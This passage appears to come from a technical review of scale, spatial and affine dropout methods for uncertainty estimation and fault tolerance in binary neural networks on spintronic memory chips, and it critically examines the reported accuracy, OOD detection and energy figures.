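IR-Net without scale dropout reached 85.4% with the usual ResNet-20 structure and 86.5% with a version that has more shortcuts, both in a single pass. The network with scale dropout was less accurate than ordinary IR-Net before sampling, and averaging many passes raised its accuracy to between IR-Net's two results. The additional passes would be hard to justify for accuracy alone.

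Ahmed and colleagues used 20 passes for larger networks and 50 for smaller ones. On the VGG network, scale dropout took 20 to 50 passes to level off, MC-DropConnect took 100, and MC dropout took 200. DropConnect removes individual weights instead of units, so it needs even more random bits than ordinary dropout.

The numbers depend on what counts as levelling off. *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (2019) tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.5 and repeated each measurement ten times:

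| Method | Passes for the lowest error | Passes to come within one standard deviation of it |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 94 | 54 |
| MC-DropConnect | 90 | 18 |

By the looser criterion, DropConnect levelled off about as early as scale dropout did on VGG, even though it uses a separate random bit for every weight. Fast convergence therefore does not require using few random bits.

Early levelling may also reflect less variation between passes rather than better sampling. If the standard deviation across passes is half as large with scale dropout as with MC dropout, a quarter as many passes give an equally precise average. If all scales equalled one, a single pass would be enough, but it would contain no information about uncertainty.

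### Errors in the drop probability

To simulate errors in the random-bit generators, Ahmed and colleagues added normally distributed noise to p. They tested networks that had trained with the noise and networks that had not, using one, two and three times the expected standard deviation. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Variation | Trained without variation | Trained with variation |
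|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 91.52% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 1× | 91.65% | 91.78% |
| ResNet-18 | 2× | 91.59% | 91.77% |
| ResNet-18 | 3× | 91.58% | 91.71% |
| VGG | none | 90.45% | – |
| VGG | 1× | 90.28% | 90.52% |
| VGG | 2× | 90.26% | 90.52% |
| VGG | 3× | 90.30% | 90.55% |

Accuracy did not fall steadily as the variation grew. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the small improvement after training with variation to the additional randomness. But if the noise in p averages zero and the simulation draws it independently for every bit, it adds no randomness, because a bit whose drop probability varies around 0.2 is still 0 in 20% of cases. The differences in the table would then come from separate training runs and different random masks.

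A lasting error is more relevant to real hardware. A badly made generator might drop the scales too often in every pass, and one generator may serve the whole network. Ahmed and colleagues describe the largest variation as 10%, which could be relative (from 0.2 to 0.22) or absolute (from 0.2 to 0.3). By the formula for one layer, the variance would rise by 7% or 31%, respectively. At p = 0.5, the same two errors would lower it by only 1% or 4%. The variance is therefore more sensitive to hardware errors in layers with a low drop probability, even if accuracy hardly changes.

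### Noisy and rotated images

Ahmed and colleagues first tested whether the uncertainty grows on unfamiliar inputs by adding increasing amounts of noise to an image of a ship. They ran the VGG network 100 times on each of the 12 versions. From the fifth version on, the network labelled the ship a truck or a bird, and its outputs scattered widely. The wide scatter is the desired behaviour, but this test used only one image.

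In a larger test, Ahmed and colleagues rotated all the CIFAR-10 test images by up to 90 degrees. Accuracy fell similarly for scale dropout, MC dropout, an ordinary network and a deep ensemble of five networks, though the ensemble was slightly more accurate. Entropy rose for all methods and was highest for scale dropout. The researchers interpret this higher entropy as better uncertainty estimation.

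The comparison with MC dropout depends on placement, because Ahmed and colleagues applied scale dropout to all the binary layers but MC dropout only to the features entering the classifier. They chose this placement to keep the accuracies similar. When they applied MC dropout to all layers, its entropy increased too, but its accuracy fell by more than three percentage points. This result supports using scale dropout to add randomness throughout a network with little loss of accuracy.

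They attribute the lead over the ensemble partly to the number of networks available, since the ensemble has only five. But the number of networks does not determine how much they disagree. Five separately trained networks can disagree much more about a rotated image than a thousand nearly identical ones.

### Does higher entropy mean better uncertainty?

High entropy is appropriate only when the network is likely to be wrong. Suppose that a network labels half of a set of rotated images correctly, and that it always gives its preferred class the same probability and divides the rest equally among the other nine:

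| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Entropy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.54 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.26 | 2.01 |

The network with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has the lowest NLL. The one with 20% confidence has higher entropy, but its confidence matches its accuracy less closely. A network that gave each class 10% for every image would have the highest possible entropy, but its predictions would give the user no information about the image.

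NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that such rules discourage both overstating and understating uncertainty. The Brier score is also proper, but entropy is not, because it does not depend on the correct label.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a more informative version of the rotation test, measuring the Brier score as well as entropy on rotated MNIST digits. The methods had similar accuracy but clearly different Brier scores. Variational inference with a separate distribution for each weight had high entropy and the best Brier score under strong rotation, so higher entropy can accompany better uncertainty estimates.

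In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had the highest entropy on house-number images, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. But its calibration error rose sharply as they distorted CIFAR-10 images more strongly, and ensembles and MC dropout tended to do better. Ensembles were the best calibrated under strong distortion, and five members were enough for most of the benefit. High entropy on unfamiliar images therefore need not mean good calibration under distortion, so the ensemble's lower entropy in the scale dropout experiment is weak evidence against it.

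Entropy also combines two kinds of uncertainty: disagreement between passes and low confidence within each pass. Suppose every pass gives two classes 50% each. The entropy of the average is 0.69, although the passes agree completely. It is also 0.69 if half the passes give the first class 99% and the other half give it 1%. To separate these cases, *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* uses mutual information, here the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the passes. It is 0 in the first case and about 0.64 in the second. The higher entropy of scale dropout could come from disagreement between passes or from a binary network that is less confident in each pass.

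More recent evaluations use several measures together. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares a lightweight ensemble with MC dropout and deep ensembles by NLL, Brier score and calibration, on both familiar and shifted data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends combining measures because calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under shift. Adding NLL to the rotation test would require no new network passes, since the correct labels are known.

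The medical segmentation results show why the size of the uncertainty is a poor criterion by itself. MC dropout marked some correctly labelled regions as uncertain, while Ahmed and colleagues describe the uncertainty from scale dropout as limited to the areas around errors. They treat lower uncertainty as an advantage in segmentation but higher uncertainty as an advantage in the rotation test. Both judgments could be right if uncertainty is higher where the model makes more errors. However, the segmentation evidence consists of example images with uncertainty rescaled from 0 to 1, not a measurement over all the pixels.

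## Affine dropout: random weights and biases before normalization

Affine dropout is meant to keep a network accurate when the memory cells that store its weights are faulty or drift, whereas spatial and scale dropout mainly reduce the number of random bits needed. Ahmed and colleagues combined affine dropout with a rearranged normalization layer, and together they need only two random bits per layer in each pass. The passes still differ, so the network also provides an uncertainty estimate.

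### What faults do to a weighted sum

The conductance that represents a weight in a memory cell varies with manufacturing and temperature and can drift over time. A cell can also hold the wrong value because a write failed or the cell later lost its contents. In a binary network, such a bit flip turns a weight of +1 into −1 or the reverse.

Suppose a random fraction f of a layer's binary weights flip. Each flipped weight reverses the sign of its product, so a weighted sum s becomes (1 − 2f)s on average. A sum of 100 shrinks to 80 with 10% of the weights flipped, and to 60 with 20%. The flips also scatter the sums around the new average. In the example layer, which adds 2,304 products, the standard deviation is about 29 when f is 10%. Batch normalization still subtracts the mean it stored during training, which no longer matches the smaller sums.

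Ahmed and colleagues treat all such faults as noise that is added to the weighted sum or multiplies it. They expect a network trained with random additions and multiplications to tolerate this noise. The approach needs no model of a particular memory technology, whereas training with simulated faults may help only against the faults in the simulation. Engineers can also recalibrate each chip, but this takes computation and requires storing data on the chip. Another option is error-correcting codes, whose memory overhead Ahmed (2024) puts at up to 15% in *Scalable and Efficient Methods for Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction in Deep Learning*.

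### Multiply and add first, normalize afterwards

A conventional normalization layer first standardizes its input and then multiplies by γ and adds β. Inverted normalization reverses the order:

u = γs + β, then y = (u − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where s is the weighted sum and each channel has its own weight γ and bias β. In most of the networks, μ and σ² come from all channels and positions of one input in each pass, as in layer normalization. The segmentation network instead normalizes groups of channels, each containing an eighth of the layer's channels.

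Recomputing the mean and variance already gives some protection without any random bits. For example, three channels with weighted sums of 2, 6 and 7 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so their normalized values are −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93, ignoring the weights and biases. If drift shrinks all the sums by 20%, to 1.6, 4.8 and 5.6, the recomputed mean and standard deviation shrink too and the output stays the same. A layer that kept using 5 and 2.16 would output −1.57, −0.09 and 0.28, and the sign of the second channel would be wrong. Recomputing removes only changes that the channels share, so most of the scatter from bit flips, which differs between channels, remains.

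This protection delays processing on the chip, which has to compute all 512 × 64 = 32,768 values in the example layer before it can calculate their mean. With batch normalization, it can process each value immediately. In a binary network without shortcuts, the chip can skip the division, because dividing by a positive number does not change a sign. Each channel then outputs +1 wherever its u is above the layer's average.

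### Four states for each layer

Affine dropout randomly removes the weights and biases of the inverted normalization layer. They become

γ̂ = a·γ + (1 − a)·1 and β̂ = b·β,

where the bits a and b are independent and each equals 0 with probability p = 0.3. As in scale dropout, dropped weights become ones so that the weighted sums survive. Dropped biases can safely become zeros because they only add to the sums.

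Let the three channels have weights of 1.3, 0.7 and 1 and biases of −0.3, 0.6 and 0. The layer then has four possible states:

| State | Probability | Values before normalization | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 49% | 2.3, 4.8, 7.0 | −1.25, 0.05, 1.20 |
| Weights dropped | 21% | 1.7, 6.6, 7.0 | −1.41, 0.62, 0.79 |
| Biases dropped | 21% | 2.6, 4.2, 7.0 | −1.10, −0.22, 1.32 |
| Both dropped | 9% | 2.0, 6.0, 7.0 | −1.39, 0.46, 0.93 |

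The second channel is negative in one state, so in a binary network its output would change sign in 21% of passes. The third channel has a weight of 1 and a bias of 0, so dropping them leaves its own value at 7 in every state. Its output still ranges from 0.79 to 1.32 because the other two channels change the mean and standard deviation.

With p = 0.3, a network rarely keeps everything. Five layers have ten bits, and all ten are 1 in only 2.8% of passes.

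### What the normalization cancels

A weight that is equal in all channels has no effect on its own. If all three weights were 1.3 and there were no biases, the values before normalization would be 2.6, 7.8 and 9.1. Their mean and standard deviation would also be 1.3 times those of the original sums, so the output would still be −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93, the same as with the weights dropped. A bias that is equal in all channels also has no effect, because the layer subtracts the mean.

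A shared weight matters when the biases differ. For a positive weight c, normalizing cs + β gives the same result as normalizing s + β/c, apart from the small constant ε. A shared weight of 2 therefore halves the influence of the biases, and dropping the weight restores it. So the random bit for the weights affects the output through differences between channels and through the relative size of the biases.

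In scale dropout, batch normalization is applied to each channel separately, so it can cancel each channel's positive scale. Layer normalization is applied to the channels together and cancels only the scale and shift common to all of them, so affine dropout can affect the output during training even when a whole mini-batch shares one mask.

### Random starting values

Normalization layers usually start with all weights at one and all biases at zero. With those values, the four states would be identical and affine dropout would have no effect at the start of training. Ahmed and colleagues instead draw the initial weights from a normal distribution centred on one and the biases from one centred on zero, both with a spread of 0.3. They also argue that equal starting values could receive equal gradients and stay equal throughout training. This argument is less convincing because the weighted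 sums and gradients differ between channels.

The paper calls 0.3 the variance of the initial weights, which would make the standard deviation 0.55 and about 3% of the weights negative. If 0.3 is instead the standard deviation, about two thirds of the weights start between 0.7 and 1.3, and almost none are negative. Dropping a weight sets it to 1, so dropping a negative weight reverses the sign of the channel's contribution, a much larger disturbance than changing 1.3 to 1.

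Ahmed and colleagues found that a larger spread can make the network more robust to faults but can lower fault-free accuracy by 1% to 2%. They expect a smaller p, such as 0.1 or 0.2, to improve fault-free accuracy but make the network less robust.

### Two bits from one generator

The method has two versions. Element-wise affine dropout gives every weight and every bias its own bit, so the example layer with 512 output channels would need 1,024 bits per pass. Vector-wise affine dropout uses one bit for all the weights and another for all the biases. Ahmed and colleagues use the vector-wise version in their experiments.

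The element-wise version can produce a spread even if all weights are equal, because some channels keep their weight while others drop it. It also resembles faults more closely, since faults affect channels differently. With the vector-wise version, the network trains on only four fixed patterns per layer.

Ahmed and colleagues write that the vector-wise version samples two masks but needs only one random number generator per layer. This is possible if the generator runs twice. At 15 ns per bit, a magnetic generator needs 30 ns for both bits, and a small circuit has to store the first while the generator produces the second. Using a single bit for both masks would also require only one generator, but the layer would then have only two states, and the masks would not be independent. The paper does not describe the circuit, and the energy comparison in their *NeuSpin* overview does not include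 affine dropout.

### Simulated chips with faulty memory

The fault experiments covered four tasks:

| Task | Network | Bits per weight | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-18 | 1 | 1 |
| Recognizing spoken commands | M5, a five-layer convolutional network | 8 | 8 |
| Finding blood vessels in retinal photographs | U-Net | 1 | 4 |
| Forecasting atmospheric carbon dioxide | Two LSTM layers and an output layer | 8 | 8 |

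Ahmed and colleagues say they placed inverted normalization after every convolutional layer. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, has no convolutional layers, and they do not explain where they placed the normalization in it.

For each fault setting, Ahmed and colleagues simulated 100 chips with different random faults and reported the mean and standard deviation. The faults were either bit flips or conductance noise drawn from a normal distribution. They added the noise to the weights in 8-bit networks and to the normalized activations, just before the sign function, in binary networks. They tested multiplicative noise only on the carbon dioxide task, though they state that the results carry over to the other tasks.

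The largest gains in accuracy were:

| Fault | Over other dropout methods | Over a plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance noise | 55.62% | 53.55% |
| Bit flips | 42.06% | 58.11% |

The other dropout methods were SpinDrop and spatial dropout. The error (RMSE) in forecasting carbon dioxide fell by up to 30.2% under additive noise, 46.7% under multiplicative noise and 51.84% under bit flips. Segmentation improved only marginally under conductance noise. Results also varied less from chip to chip under bit flips.

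### At what fault level?

Ahmed and colleagues do not state the fault levels at which these maxima occur, and they show accuracy at different levels only in plots. But the reported numbers are enough to estimate how poorly the comparison networks performed. Without faults, affine dropout reached 89.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 85.28% on spoken commands. If the gains are percentage points and faults do not raise accuracy, the plain network was at most 31.7% accurate (89.82 − 58.11) where it trailed by 58.11 points. By the same reasoning, the other dropout method was at most 34.2% accurate at its largest deficit.

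Both maxima therefore come from fault levels at which the comparison network had lost well over half its accuracy, so they are a poor guide to the benefit on a chip with only a few faults. Estimating that benefit would require the accuracy at the fault rates that real chips have.

The maxima also suggest that ordinary and spatial dropout can give some protection against bit flips but not necessarily against conductance noise. Under conductance noise, affine dropout led the plain network by at most 53.55 points but led another dropout method by 55.62 points at one setting, so the plain network must have been at least two points better than that method there. Under bit flips, affine dropout led the plain network by 58.11 points at one setting but never led the other dropout methods by more than 42.06, so those methods must have been at least 16 points better than the plain network at that setting.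 These comparisons assume that the maxima cover the same tasks and fault levels.

### Normalization or dropout?

The experiments always used affine dropout together with inverted normalization, so the gains could come from either. Separating their effects would require at least two more networks, one with layer normalization in the usual order and one with inverted normalization but no dropout. Ahmed and colleagues report neither, though they describe normalizing each input as an additional source of robustness.

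Other work shows that normalization alone can help. *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization* had already proposed this in 2020. In *Examining the Role and Limits of Batchnorm Optimization to Mitigate Diverse Hardware-noise*, Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Kim (2023) explored adjusting batch normalization on the device to counter read noise and drift, with almost no retraining. Ahmed describes a method that recalibrates batch normalization using 0.2% of the training data and recovers up to 72.32% in accuracy. That is more than the largest gain with affine dropout, although the faults and networks differ. Unlike inverted normalization, which adapts to each input, these methods adjust the normalization to a particular chip.

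Part of the gain in the binary networks needs a different explanation. Their conductance noise enters after normalization, so normalization in the same layer cannot remove it. The order of operations may still matter, because inverted normalization always passes on values with a standard deviation of about one. In the usual order, γ sets the scale last, and a small γ makes the values more vulnerable to noise of a fixed size.

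For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the sign of about 15% of activations that are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If γ has reduced their standard deviation to 0.25, the noise changes the sign of about 35%. The comparison would then favour inverted normalization even without random bits, provided that the simulation added the noise after the multiplication by γ in the conventional networks, which the paper does not make clear.

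Some of the benefit may well come from dropout, since Ahmed and colleagues found that more random starting values could improve robustness. But those values also change the network when dropout is off, so this finding does not isolate the effect of the random bits.

### Rotated and noisy images

Ahmed and colleagues tested uncertainty with altered images rather than faulty memory. They rotated images in 12 steps of 7 degrees and, in a second test, added increasing amounts of uniform noise. Accuracy fell and NLL rose in both tests. They then flagged any image whose NLL exceeded a threshold, such as the average NLL on the ordinary test set. This detected up to 78.95% of the rotated images and up to 55.03% of the noisy ones.

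NLL requires the correct label, so a device in use could not apply this rule. The rule also detects errors as much as uncertainty. If the average NLL on the test set is 0.35, the rule flags every image whose correct class has a probability below exp(−0.35), or about 0.70. This includes every misclassified image, because its correct class cannot have a probability above 0.5. The detection rate is therefore at least as high as the error rate whenever the threshold is below 0.69. If a network mislabelled 79% of the rotated images with complete confidence, its detection rate would still be at least 79%.

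This also affects the reported improvement of 14.61% over earlier work, which is the difference between 78.95% and 64.34%. The earlier figure comes from *Scalable Spintronics-based Bayesian Neural Network for Uncertainty Estimation* (Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues, 2023), where the network learned a distribution for each scale and the same rule was applied to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The only image classifier in the affine dropout experiments was trained on CIFAR-10, so the higher rate could reflect different images or more mistakes on rotated ones. Neither paper reports how many ordinary images the rule flags.

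Entropy is a natural substitute because it is the expected NLL if the model's probabilities were correct. It needs no label, but it misses confident mistakes. If a network gives a wrong class 98% and the correct class and one other class 1% each, the NLL is 4.6 but the entropy is only 0.11. The published detection rates therefore do not apply to a detector based on entropy, which would need its own test.

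The spread between passes can also miss errors caused by faulty hardware, because all T passes on one chip use the same faulty weights. Averaging the passes does not remove these errors, and the passes can agree closely on a wrong answer. The rotation and noise tests do not measure whether uncertainty rises as the memory deteriorates. The Bayesian argument does not settle this either, because Ahmed and colleagues cite Gal and Ghahramani's result for ordinary dropout but derive no training penalty for weights that drop to ones.

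### Later work on detectors without labels

The final report on the NeuSpin project, which Mehdi Tahoori led at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists inverted normalization among the main results. The project ended in September 2024, and no further publications are planned, according to the report. Related work has since moved away from randomly dropping normalization parameters. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* replaces random bits with stored normalization layers. Ahmed and colleagues measure uncertainty without labels, using entropy and the largest difference between the ensemble members' outputs for any class.

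In *A Low-Power Bayesian Head Using SOT-MRAM Arrays*, Quintino Palhares, Miquel and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that a device could use. They randomly add or subtract up to 7 from partial sums of at most 64, but only at test time, so an existing binary network needs no retraining. The device runs 25 passes and rejects an input if the variance of the predictions is above the third quartile of the variances on the training data.

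Rotating CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy from 90% to 35% and raised the variance. Accuracy was on average 34.29% higher among the inputs the rule accepted than among all inputs. On MNIST the improvement was only 9.61%. The rule would also reject about a quarter of familiar images if they behaved like the training data. The simulation also included variation in transistors and converters, which, according to the paper, makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart.

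This design loses most of the saving in random bits because each column of the array uses up to 16 magnetic devices, each with its own shift register to generate random bits. Quintino Palhares and colleagues report an energy of 454 femtojoules for 25 passes. But at their figures of 19 microwatts per column and 15.9 nanoseconds per sample, 25 samples from a single column would use about 7,600 femtojoules, roughly 17 times as much.

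## The three variants compared

Ahmed and colleagues introduced each variant in its own paper and compared it with some of their earlier designs. None of these papers tests all four kinds of dropout together, so a full comparison has to combine their results. In the table, SpinDrop is the element-wise design, and the example layer is again the one with 256 input and 512 output maps. Blank cells mean the papers give no figure. Numbers from different rows are not comparable, and even within a row the conditions sometimes differ.

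| Measure | SpinDrop | Spatial | Scale | Affine | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits per pass, example layer | 147,456 | 256 | 1 | 2 | |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, VGG | 91.95% | 90.34% | 90.45% | | *Scale-Dropout* |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, ResNet-18 | 90.48% | 91.34% | 91.52% | | *Scale-Dropout* |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, ResNet-18, new runs | 89.82% | 90.5% | | 89.82% | *Enhancing Reliability* |
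| Breast tumours, IoU | 68.17% | 56.12% | 69.69% | | *Scale-Dropout* |
| Retinal vessels, mean IoU | 67.93% | 64.6% | | 67.54% | *Enhancing Reliability* |
| House numbers flagged as OOD, ResNet-18 | | 99.98% | 91.53% | | *Scale-Dropout* |
| Rotated images flagged as OOD | | | | 78.95% | *Enhancing Reliability* |
| Energy per image, LeNet-5 | 2.00 µJ | 0.68 µJ | 0.18 µJ | | *NeuSpin* |

### Accuracy differs little

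SpinDrop has the highest accuracy on VGG, by about 1.5 points, but the lowest on ResNet-18, about one point behind spatial and scale dropout. Spatial and scale dropout differ by 0.11 points on one network and 0.18 on the other, or 11 and 18 images in 10,000. With a test set of that size and accuracy near 91%, the standard error from sampling test images is about 0.3 points.

Differences between training runs can be even larger. In the affine paper, Ahmed and colleagues report new ResNet-18 results for SpinDrop and spatial dropout that are 0.66 and 0.84 points below the earlier ones. Affine dropout's 89.82% is 1.7 points below scale dropout's 91.52%, but much of that gap may come from the training set-up. Among the affine paper's own results, affine dropout equals SpinDrop and slightly beats the plain binary network (89.01%).

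Spatial and scale dropout differ clearly only on ResNet-20, the smallest network, with 84.71% for spatial dropout and 86.04% for scale dropout. ResNet-20's layers have just 16, 32 or 64 feature maps, so fewer maps may duplicate each other's information.

Whether scale dropout scores higher than conventional 32-bit MC dropout depends on the activation function used with MC dropout. On VGG, scale dropout reached 90.45%, while MC dropout reached 89.49% with hard tanh, which resembles the sign function of binary networks, and 91.64% with ReLU.

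The affine paper also covers two tasks without images. On spoken commands, accuracy was 83.97% for the plain network, 84.83% for SpinDrop and 85.28% for affine dropout. In forecasting carbon dioxide, the error was 0.1264 for the plain network, 0.1534 for SpinDrop (21% higher) and 0.1219 for affine dropout. Part of affine dropout's advantage may come from the changed normalization layer rather than the random bits.

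### Spatial dropout does worst on segmentation

The variants differ more clearly on segmentation. Spatial dropout has the lowest score on both medical data sets, 12 points of IoU below SpinDrop on breast tumours and 3.3 points below it on retinal vessels. The retinal gap may look small partly because the score is a mean over classes. If vessels and background count equally and the background score hardly changes, the gap for vessels alone is nearly 7 points.

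The other scores in *Scale-Dropout* show what kind of errors spatial dropout makes. For every 100 true tumour pixels, they imply:

| Method | Tumour pixels found | Healthy pixels marked as tumour |
|---|---|---|
| SpinDrop | 74 | 11 |
| Spatial dropout | 69 | 22 |
| Scale dropout | 77 | 11 |

Spatial dropout finds somewhat less of the tumour and marks twice as much healthy tissue by mistake.

Dropping whole maps could cause this because neighbouring errors no longer cancel. A 3 × 3 convolution adds nine neighbouring values from each map. If each value contributes c, the sum has a variance of p(1 − p) · 9c² with separate bits and p(1 − p) · 81c² with one shared bit, so sharing the bit triples the standard deviation. A classifier can tolerate much of this noise because it combines evidence from the whole image and only the winning class counts. A segmentation network has to label every pixel,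 and a small disturbance can change the label near the edge of a tumour.

Scale and affine dropout avoid this problem because their random bits change the strength of each channel without removing its map or altering its spatial pattern.

However, the evidence does not show that spatial dropout is generally unsuitable for segmentation. *Spatial-SpinDrop* tested only on CIFAR-10, so both segmentation results come from later papers that use spatial dropout as a baseline for a newer method. Neither paper reports where it placed the baseline's dropout layers. Placement matters a great deal in binary networks, since spatial dropout before every convolutional layer cut VGG's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 75%. The drop probability may also have been too high. The affine paper used 0.3 for its own models, while Ahmed and colleagues recommended 0.1 to 0.2 for spatial dropout. If the baseline also used 0.3,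 some of the loss comes from that choice.

Spatial dropout has not done the same damage in networks with higher precision. It improved the body outlines in Rock and colleagues' experiments and hardly changed Wong and colleagues' brain tumour results. The damage is therefore more likely to come from combining binary weights with dropped maps than from dropped maps alone.

For scale dropout, Ahmed and colleagues tested two more data sets and compared the results with 32-bit networks:

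| Data set | 32-bit network | 32-bit MC dropout | Scale dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 82.55% | 81.67% | 88.07% |
| Breast tumours | 67.65% | 71.82% | 69.69% |
| COVID-19 lung scans | 72.86% | 72.88% | 74.43% |

The text mentions a "69.69% reduction" in IoU on breast tumours, but 69.69% is the score itself, and the reduction is 2.1 points. Surprisingly, a network with one-bit weights beats its 32-bit counterpart by 5.5 points on skin cancer. The skin data set has only 200 images, so binary weights may have reduced overfitting. The 32-bit baseline may also have needed more tuning.

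### High detection rates come with many false alarms

Both *Scale-Dropout* and *Spatial-SpinDrop* report detecting up to 100% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Across six OOD data sets and three networks, spatial dropout has the higher detection rate in 11 of 18 comparisons and scale dropout in four, with three ties. The largest gap is on STL10 photographs with ResNet-18, where spatial dropout flags 97.39% and scale dropout 78.61%.

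Scale dropout has the advantage of a stricter threshold, 0.95 against 0.9 for spatial dropout, which flags more images of every kind. When Ahmed and colleagues raised scale dropout's threshold to 0.99, detection of CIFAR-10 images with uniform noise rose from 77.77% to 81.78% on ResNet-18. Spatial dropout's lead would probably grow if both methods used the same threshold. However, spatial dropout's ResNet-18 figures come from the better of two placements, and *Spatial-SpinDrop* does not report how many familiar images the rule flags.

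For scale dropout, the false alarms are known. The last column subtracts the share of familiar images flagged from the share of noisy ones flagged:

| Network | Ordinary CIFAR-10 test images flagged | CIFAR-10 with uniform noise flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 22.6% | 88.7% | 66 points |
| ResNet-18 | 22.5% | 77.8% | 55 points |
| ResNet-20 | 59.0% | 93.6% | 35 points |

ResNet-20 has the highest detection rate of the three but is the worst at separating the two kinds of image, because it flags almost everything, including most of the images it was trained to recognize. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as an accurate reflection of a small network's limits. But ResNet-20 is about 86% accurate, so it must label most of the familiar images it flags correctly.

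False alarms matter even more when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose VGG is run on 9,900 ordinary images and 100 noisy ones. It flags about 89 of the noisy images and 2,234 of the ordinary ones, so only about one flagged image in 26 is noisy.

Some flags on ordinary images are useful, because they catch mistakes. The images that VGG accepted were 97.45% correct, compared with 90.45% for the whole test set. By these figures, the rule flags about 2,260 of 10,000 test images, of which about 760 are mistakes and 1,500 are correct answers. (The paper calls the 97.45% an acceptance rate for correct predictions, which is impossible when the network accepts only 77% of images.)

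The rule also tends to flag more images when a distortion does more harm to recognition. Ahmed and colleagues tested scale dropout on 15 standard distortions of CIFAR-10, such as blur and fog. VGG mislabelled 83% of the distorted images and the rule flagged 87%. When they first rescaled the channels of the distorted images to match the training data, the error fell to 50% and the share flagged fell to 58%. Brightening the images lowered accuracy by only 6.9 points, and the rule flagged 29.5% of them, just seven points more than for ordinary images. It is reasonable for the rule to flag more images when errors rise, but this makes the detection rate depend strongly on preprocessing. If the researchers fed the OOD data sets to the network without rescaling, part of the near-perfect detection could come from inputs on the wrong scale.

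Neither paper tests the same rule on a single pass with dropout off. Softmax confidence from one pass already ranks unfamiliar inputs fairly well, so the published rates do not show how much the random passes add. None of the papers on the three variants reports calibration error. A fair test would use the same network and the same T for every variant, and set each threshold to flag the same share of ordinary images, for example 5%. Affine dropout would need a new rule, because its published rates use NLL, which requires the correct labels.

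### What the energy figures compare

The summary table in *NeuSpin* places accuracy and energy side by side and adds two methods that do not use dropout:

| Method | Accuracy | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|
| SpinDrop | 91.95% | 2.00 µJ |
| Spatial dropout | 90.34% | 0.68 µJ |
| Scale dropout | 90.45% | 0.18 µJ |
| Bayesian sub-set inference | 90.62% | 0.30 µJ |
| SpinBayes | – | 0.26 µJ |

Bayesian sub-set inference learns a distribution only for the scale vector. SpinBayes stores several versions of each layer's weights in separate memory arrays, and a random selector picks one array for each pass. With four arrays per layer, two random bits are enough to select one, but the weights take four times the memory.

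For the three dropout methods, the table lists accuracies for VGG on CIFAR-10 and energies for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits. Scale dropout has the same accuracy as spatial dropout on the first network and uses a quarter of the energy on the second, so the table doesn't show that both results hold for a single network.

Scale dropout also has an energy estimate for VGG, 0.29 µJ, which is the right figure to pair with the 90.45% accuracy. The match is still inexact because the energy estimate assumes ten passes, while Ahmed and colleagues used 20 to measure the accuracy of larger networks. Doubling the passes would bring the energy to about 0.58 µJ.

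The VGG estimate of 0.29 µJ looks low. The example VGG layer alone takes about 75 million multiplications per pass if its maps are 8 × 8, while the whole of LeNet-5 in its usual form takes about 0.4 million. Yet the energy estimate for VGG is only 1.6 times that for LeNet-5. A memory array computes all its columns at once, so energy need not grow in proportion to the multiplications, but the paper does not list the steps behind its estimate.

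The three dropout designs also use different types of memory. Scale dropout's junctions, which have a separate writing path, can have a far higher resistance. Higher resistance reduces the currents in the array and the energy used for each multiplication, regardless of the kind of dropout.

By a rough count, spatial dropout in LeNet-5 needs at most about 226 random bits per pass, one for each of the six maps entering the second convolutional layer, the 16 maps entering the classifier and the 204 hidden units. Generating these bits over ten passes takes less than 0.01 µJ, even at the higher published figure of 3.80 pJ per bit. Spatial and scale dropout differ by 0.50 µJ, so fewer random bits can explain at most 2% of the difference. The rest must come from the memory, the surrounding circuits or the assumptions of the estimate.

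The bits may account for more of the energy difference between SpinDrop and spatial dropout. SpinDrop redraws 150 bits at each of 100 window positions in the second convolutional layer, for a total of about 15,600 bits per pass across the network. Generating the bits for ten passes would take between 0.05 and 0.59 µJ, depending on which published figure for energy per bit is right. The two designs differ by 1.32 µJ, so sharing bits could explain 4% to 44% of the difference.

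### Savings over other chips

Two of the papers claim larger energy savings over chips from other groups. *Spatial-SpinDrop* reports a saving of up to 94.11 times over a conventional FPGA. Its design uses 0.68 µJ per image, so the FPGA would have to use 64 µJ, but the highest figure in the paper's table is 46 µJ, which gives a factor of 68. *Scale-Dropout* claims a saving of more than 100 times, and its table supports this, since one FPGA design uses 21.09 µJ and scale dropout uses 0.18 µJ, a factor of 117.

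The FPGA figures depend heavily on how one counts, though. *Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA*, from a separate group led from Imperial College London, lists two of the same designs at far higher energies:

| FPGA design | Energy per image in *Scale-Dropout* | Energy per image in the FPGA paper |
|---|---|---|
| VIBNN (2018) | 18.97 µJ | 33,000 µJ |
| BYNQNet (2020) | 21.09 µJ | 12,000 µJ |

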